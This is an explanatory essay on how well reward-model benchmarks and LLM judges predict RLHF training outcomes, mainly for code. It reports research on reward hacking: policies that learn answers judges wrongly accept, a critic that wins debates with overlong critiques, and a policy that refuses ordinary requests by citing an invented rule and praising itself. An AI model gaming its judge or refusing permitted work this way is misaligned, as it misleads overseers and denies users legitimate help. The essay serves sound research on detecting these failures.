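In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model will be. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines about 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena with answers whose correctness a script can check. The script-checked answers include solutions to short Python tasks from MBPP Plus, with 32 answers to each prompt from the same model. On these tasks, many reward models chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew.

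The researchers then used nine general reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The original Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, each reward model labeled its highest-scored answer as the better one and an answer from a randomly chosen rank as the worse one. After the copies were trained on these pairs, people compared them on Chatbot Arena without knowing which was which.

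After 12,190 votes, the chatbot trained with Athene-RM-70B was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama model. Four of the nine chatbots were rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. Reward models' accuracy at predicting human votes correlated most strongly with these ratings, at 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories, possibly because training can exploit a weakness in any one of them.

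Ai2's RewardBench includes 984 pairs of correct and buggy versions of a program, across six programming languages, but it predicted chatbot ratings poorly. Among these nine strong reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with lower chatbot ratings.

This experiment measured which chatbot people liked, so it does not show which reward model would lead to fewer bugs. It also used a fixed set of answers, so the chatbots could not learn new ways to raise their scores during training.

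### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original test with 1,865 prompts, most of them questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of its six parts, the reward model must pick one good answer from four, so guessing gives 25%. Strong reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

The six parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. None covers code. A request in the precise-instructions part may ask for variable names in a particular style, but the label depends on the names, not on whether the program works.

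A high score in the published ranking is weak evidence that a model can judge code. The 72-billion-parameter version of LMUnit came second with 82.1%, but it did worse than guessing on the Themis correctness pairs, partly because its scores are coarse.

The benchmark predicts fairly well, on average, how good a reward model is at selecting answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, including the programming test HumanEval+. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average result was 0.87. Scores on the mathematics part also strongly predicted results on HumanEval+. But the 113 models ranged from very weak to very strong, and a high correlation is easier to get across such a wide range than among a few good candidates.

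Training gave a different result. The researchers used 17 of their own reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table shows the range of scores in each group.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
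| Three weak ones from the same family | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the same family, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selection, but they barely improved the policy. Within the first group, a 19-point gap in benchmark scores had almost no effect on training. The best policy overall came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score in that group.

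Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. They found the same pattern with RM-Bench and the other benchmarks they checked, so adding code questions to RewardBench 2 would not be enough to fix it.

Someone choosing a code judge needs a benchmark that contains code, then a trial on programs written by the model the judge will score. The benchmark can be a useful first step. Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that differences between training recipes on their own code tests also appeared on RM-Bench, on the Themis benchmark and when they used the judges.

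### Why a good selector can be a bad teacher

Best-of-N uses only the answer with the highest score, while reinforcement learning uses the score of every answer. Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a task, and two judges score them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Attempt | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.7 |

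Both judges select a correct attempt. A common training method compares each score with the group's average, which is 0.55 for judge A and 0.675 for judge B. With judge B, both wrong attempts score above the average and one of the correct ones scores far below it, so training makes the wrong attempts more likely.

Shum and colleagues saw this difference while developing SWE-RM. Two early versions of their reward model raised the share of resolved software issues by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to choose among attempts. When used as a training reward, the first led to steady improvement, but the second made training unstable until it collapsed.

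The two versions did differ on two other measures. One is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. The first version's AUC was 0.095 higher. The other is calibration, which is how closely scores match success rates. For example, about 90% of the attempts that a well-calibrated judge scores at 0.9 succeed. The first version's calibration error was a third of the second's. Because both measures differed, the experiment does not show which one mattered more.

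The researchers also tested the trained policies on four benchmarks other than the one they used during development. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Source of reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Tests | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| SWE-RM | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
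| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a related objection to pairwise accuracy. The measure treats every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, but errors affect training in different ways, and some can help.

### How training finds a judge's blind spots

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of answers, but during training the answers change in response to the scores. If a particular kind of wrong answer scores well, the policy produces it more often, and the judge misjudges a growing share of the answers.

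A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Many training methods include a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. In theory, the policy that best balances score against penalty changes the share of each kind of answer according to this rule:

`new share is proportional to old share × e^(score / β)`

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct and score 0.8. Another 39% are wrong in ways the judge detects and score 0.3. The last 1% are wrong in a way the judge misses and score 1.0. The judge then ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 97.5% of the time. The table shows what happens as the penalty gets weaker.

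| Penalty weight (β) | Correct answers | Answers that fool the judge | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 1% | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 91% | 4% | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 89% | 11% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 52% | 48% | 0.90 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 93% | 0.99 |

Light training greatly improves the answers because it removes mistakes the judge can detect. Heavier training replaces correct answers with wrong ones that the judge scores highly. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score would not notice the problem.

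Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this process on grade-school mathematics problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The judges were frozen language models that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the Qwen2.5 judges on 200 problems held out of training.

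| Policy | Source of reward | Correct answers, before and after 150 steps | Answers the judge accepts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B judge | 33% / 9% | 68% / 100% |
| 0.5B | 3B judge | 33% / 25% | 57% / 91% |
| 0.5B | 7B judge | 33% / 33% | 47% / 58% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B judge | 61% / 43% | 78% / 99% |
| 1.5B | 3B judge | 61% / 59% | 69% / 90% |
| 1.5B | 7B judge | 61% / 61% | 66% / 78% |
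| 1.5B | known answers | 61% / 65% | – |

The judges accepted more answers after training, but the policies did not solve more problems. The accepted wrong answers were typically fluent solutions with a mistake. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge that Wang tested.

When Wang instead rewarded the larger policy for matching the known answers, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 problems, so the judges had caused this policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with known answers.

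Across the 12 combinations, the judges that best separated right answers from wrong ones before training also accepted a smaller share of wrong answers at the end. A judge's size did not reliably predict how well it did, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three model families gave very different results.

### Training against judges that reason

Reasoning judges do better than other judges on difficult pairs of programs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether these judges also provide better rewards for training. The prompts were general chatbot requests with no tests or known answers, so a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the standard of quality.

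The experiment had three stages:

1. gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9.
2. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then practiced predicting its scores.
3. Each judge supplied the reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. gpt-oss-120b then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

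The table compares how closely the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b before policy training with what happened to the policies. Complete agreement would be 100.

| Judge | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell by the end of training |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | fell by the end of training |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | fell by the end of training |
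| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | kept rising |

In every row, the policy ended up with close to the maximum score from the judge that trained it. The agreement figures could not have been used to predict which policies gpt-oss-120b would also score highly. The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, but gpt-oss-120b scored the policy it trained far higher than the one trained by the 14B judge with rubrics. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

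The rising scores were misleading too. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them and praise its own refusal. It did this in every one of the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected. gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high scores even after several changes to its instructions.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a popular chatbot benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the small Llama policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5.

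The reasoning judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b, so they probably shared some of its blind spots. A policy that exploited a shared blind spot would score well with both. Using a stronger model to check a policy is therefore not enough if that model resembles the judge used in training. Code can also be checked by running it on new tests, and persuasive text cannot influence the results. Liu and colleagues did not study code, so it is unclear how often reasoning judges would fail this way on code.

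### Training with a debate opponent

A critic can help a weaker judge label answers, but tests of this keep the policy and the critic fixed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained both at once in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered a competition-style mathematics problem as the solver and argued that the solution was wrong as the critic. A smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and decided whether the final answer was correct.

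The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy and never gave them to the judge.

| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers. That gain is only 2 points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than the critic's effect after accuracy peaked. Accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, but with the judge alone it fell as training continued, even though the reward kept rising. Staying near the peak matters most on tasks without known answers, where a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training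 should stop.

Weakening the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length made a single critique less helpful. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for most of the loss, but made no difference with the normal judge.

The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side, even though this usually makes judges more accurate on fixed benchmarks. Using a critic that did not train along with the solver was no better than using no critic.

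The critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing long critiques. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate this way, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the experiment. Such a short limit could be a problem in code review, where explaining a subtle bug may require tracing several functions.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, point out that only the solver's first answer matters after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the truth, and accept that the critic may make false claims if this improves the solver. A developer who wants a critic to explain bugs to people would need a different training goal.

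Debate training is also slower, because half of each batch trains the critic and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter. They have tested it only on mathematics with checkable answers. They name maintainable code as an example of what tests cannot measure, but have not trained on it.

### Fewer bugs or different bugs

A policy trained with a code judge may write fewer of the bugs that the judge notices and more of those it misses. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs before training and another 1,000 afterwards, with these results (the numbers are invented):

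| Programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the tests used in training | 120 | 60 |
| Pass those tests but fail on other inputs | 40 | 70 |
| Pass all tests but have a security flaw or miss an unwritten requirement | 20 | 50 |
| **Total with a fault** | **180** | **180** |

The training tests would show that failures had halved, although the number of faulty programs had not changed.

New tests can reveal the faults in the second row if they come from a source that neither the judge nor the policy trained on, and if developers don't use them to decide when to stop training. SWE-RM's results include evidence of this kind from four further benchmarks that played no part in its development. Adding SWE-RM to the tests raised the share of tasks solved on these benchmarks by 1.5 to 2.5 points. But all four benchmarks score programs by running them, so they would miss most of the faults in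 the third row. The training results for CodeScaler and CGPO also rely on tests.

Finding those faults takes independent review. The reviewers should not know which policy wrote a program, and they should see a random sample that includes programs the judge accepted, since they cannot find the bugs it missed by reading only the programs it flagged. The comparison also needs a second policy that differs only in its judge, such as one trained for equally long with a general reward model. Otherwise, extra training alone could explain an improvement. Reviewers should record how many tasks each policy completed, because a policy can reduce its bugs by attempting less.

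Some bugs appear only after people start using the code. Developers can count how many changes they later revert, but this count includes working code they revert because plans change, and it misses the many bugs they repair without reverting anything. Bug reports linked to the change that caused the bug are more precise. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* collected such reports, and developers could also use its method to compare code from two policies over equal periods.

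These comparisons need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of faulty programs from 10% to 8%, at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,200 programs from each policy. For a fall in the share of reverted changes from 2% to 1.5%, they would need about 10,800 changes from each.
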